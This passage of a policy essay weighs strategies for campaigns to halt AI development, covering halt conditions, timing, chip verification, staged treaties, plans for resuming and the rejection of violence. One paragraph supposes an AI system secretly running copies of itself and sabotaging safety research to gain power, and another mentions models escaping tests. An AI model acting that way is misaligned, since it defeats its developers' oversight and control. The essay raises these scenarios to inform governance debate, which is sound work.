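Voluntary commitments by companies show how vague the conditions for a halt can be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines the policy of Magic, an AI company. Magic sets a clear condition when it promises to halt development if its models pass certain benchmark scores before its tests for dangerous capabilities are ready. It also says it may delay or pause development "in the worst case" if a test finds a dangerous capability, but the review finds no explicit threshold for doing so and no definition of sufficient containment. A campaign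 for a conditional halt would need to specify who runs the test, what result triggers the halt and what ends it.

IFP applies the same idea to pacing. It wants the government to set thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP hopes precise thresholds would allow a compromise between people who expect AI to speed up its own development and people who don't. This is a sensible way to handle that disagreement, but where the resources go matters, because in Gan's model safety research lowers the risk far more than serving customers does.

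IFP also wants its measures to be worthwhile even if the feared risks never appear, and to avoid putting more careful companies and countries at a disadvantage. An immediate halt would fail the first test, but someone who thinks the danger is already close would see that as an argument against the test.

### When should development stop?

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks developers should move quickly to human-level AI, where he expects safety research to be most productive, and then pause briefly before full deployment. In one of his scenarios, human-level AI is five years away, but for some levels of risk the best plan is to speed up development enough to launch after 1.3 years.

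Gan's results favour an early pause over a late one if safety research achieves little, because a much more dangerous model already exists during a late pause. Bostrom's main models leave out this danger, and he mostly counts the people who die of other causes while they wait. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether a company could keep control of a human-level system for months, which the attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt.

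Waiting could make a halt easier to agree on, because people may be more willing to stop once they can see what the AI does, and a shorter halt would mean giving up less. But the rewards of continuing would also be closer, which could make people less willing to stop. Scher and colleagues add that waiting makes a halt harder to verify, because chips spread to more places and more companies learn to make them.

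Campaigners can begin before settling all of this. Negotiating a treaty takes years, so even someone who wants a late halt to development has a reason to start campaigning now.

### Asking for the means to slow down first

Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI and favour a halt, propose building an "Off Switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development if they decided to. They argue that it would be useful even to people who don't worry about losing control of AI, because its monitoring could also help against terrorism and international instability.

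Much of the technology for checking how a country uses its chips without revealing the country's secrets doesn't exist yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes possible methods, such as having the chips report on the code they run, repeating a sample of their calculations, or measuring a data centre's power use. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on this. Fist and colleagues warn that without better verification, pacing AI development could in practice mean pausing it, because governments would have no way to permit safe work while stopping the rest.

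Failure would probably matter least with this demand, since even a small research programme leaves something a later government could use. But tools for controlling AI can also serve an authoritarian government. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lasting bad government under their own plan as medium, higher than the other dangers they consider. Governments might also build the switch and never use it, while voters assume the problem is solved. And opponents will treat the demand as a first step towards a halt, because the people making it want one.

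### Agreements in stages, and a way to resume

A campaign could also ask for a series of smaller agreements. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, then pause development six years later. Each agreement would give inspectors practice and might do some good even if the next never came. But governments might stop at an early stage, which could be worse than having no agreement if much of the restricted work moved to far less careful developers.

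Monitoring needs to get faster as a pause goes on, because growing computing power lets a cheater catch up sooner. In Gan's example, inspectors who take ten months to discover cheating would be quick enough at the start of a pause but too slow a year later. An agreement could require tighter inspections every year or set an earlier date for resuming development.

Deterring cheating is also easier than preventing it. On Gan's assumptions, a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause. But few defence ministers would be satisfied with that chance, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

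A plan for resuming AI development addresses the fear that a halt would become permanent, and may win over people who want the benefits of AI. Campaigners must choose between resuming on a set date and resuming once a safety condition is met, because they may not be able to promise both. Gan tests a limit of about 1% a month on the danger, based on a proposal by the AI Futures Project. A company that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17 months to make the most advanced model in his scenario safe enough, if that research is as productive as he assumes. If it is half as productive, the company would need about 34 months, which is longer than the 30 months his scenario allows for all development before a rival catches up.

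Gan prefers to do the safety research first and then resume development at its original pace. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the cheapest plan of this kind starts with seven and a half months of research and costs customers about 4% of the value of AI services over five years. A campaign for this plan would be asking for something more concrete than an open-ended stop, but it would disappoint campaigners who expect the research to take decades.

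### Dated warnings and violence

Campaigners can limit the damage to their credibility by not predicting catastrophe within a year or two. But without a date, the danger is easy to put off and the prediction is hard to disprove. A good compromise is to give dates and probabilities for lesser events, such as a model escaping from a test, and to keep the forecast of catastrophe separate.

Non-violence should be an easier choice. Violence is wrong, and an attack would probably make success less likely and failure more harmful, because a global halt needs voters and governments to agree to it. The experiments on radical tactics are weak evidence that violence helps the wider cause, since the benefit to moderate groups was small and none of the radicals had killed anyone. The pessimist's low threshold might still tempt a few people to think that anything is justified.

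Campaign groups can't control everyone who shares their fears, but they can remove people who call for violence, and they can condemn attacks immediately, as PauseAI did after the attack on Altman's home.

### Waiting for a warning shot or preparing for one

Some people who would support a halt after a serious incident see no point in demanding one before then. They think politicians will refuse for now and that campaigners will lose influence over rules they could have won. Waiting also avoids most of the drawbacks of an ignored campaign.

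The case for preparing is that governments act quickly after a disaster and use whatever plan is available. Scher and colleagues want a treaty ready for that moment. IFP is much more doubtful about slowing down, but it also wants preparation because it fears that frightened politicians would otherwise adopt a crude measure such as a ban on data centres.

A clear warning may never come. An AI system trying to gain power might sabotage safety research or secretly run copies of itself on its developer's computers, rather than kill anyone. If the developer noticed, the public might see only another security incident. A strategy that depends on an obvious disaster would then fail in the situation campaigners fear most. The attack on Hugging Face was fairly obvious, but it led to short pauses and promises of audits, not a halt.

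Some preparation for a halt doesn't require a mass campaign. Lawyers can draft a treaty and engineers can test ways to monitor chips, and this work is unlikely to provoke a backlash. But it can't show politicians that voters care. Someone who thinks public pressure is the main thing missing has a reason to campaign openly before a warning shot, while someone who fears a backlash can do the technical work and wait to campaign.
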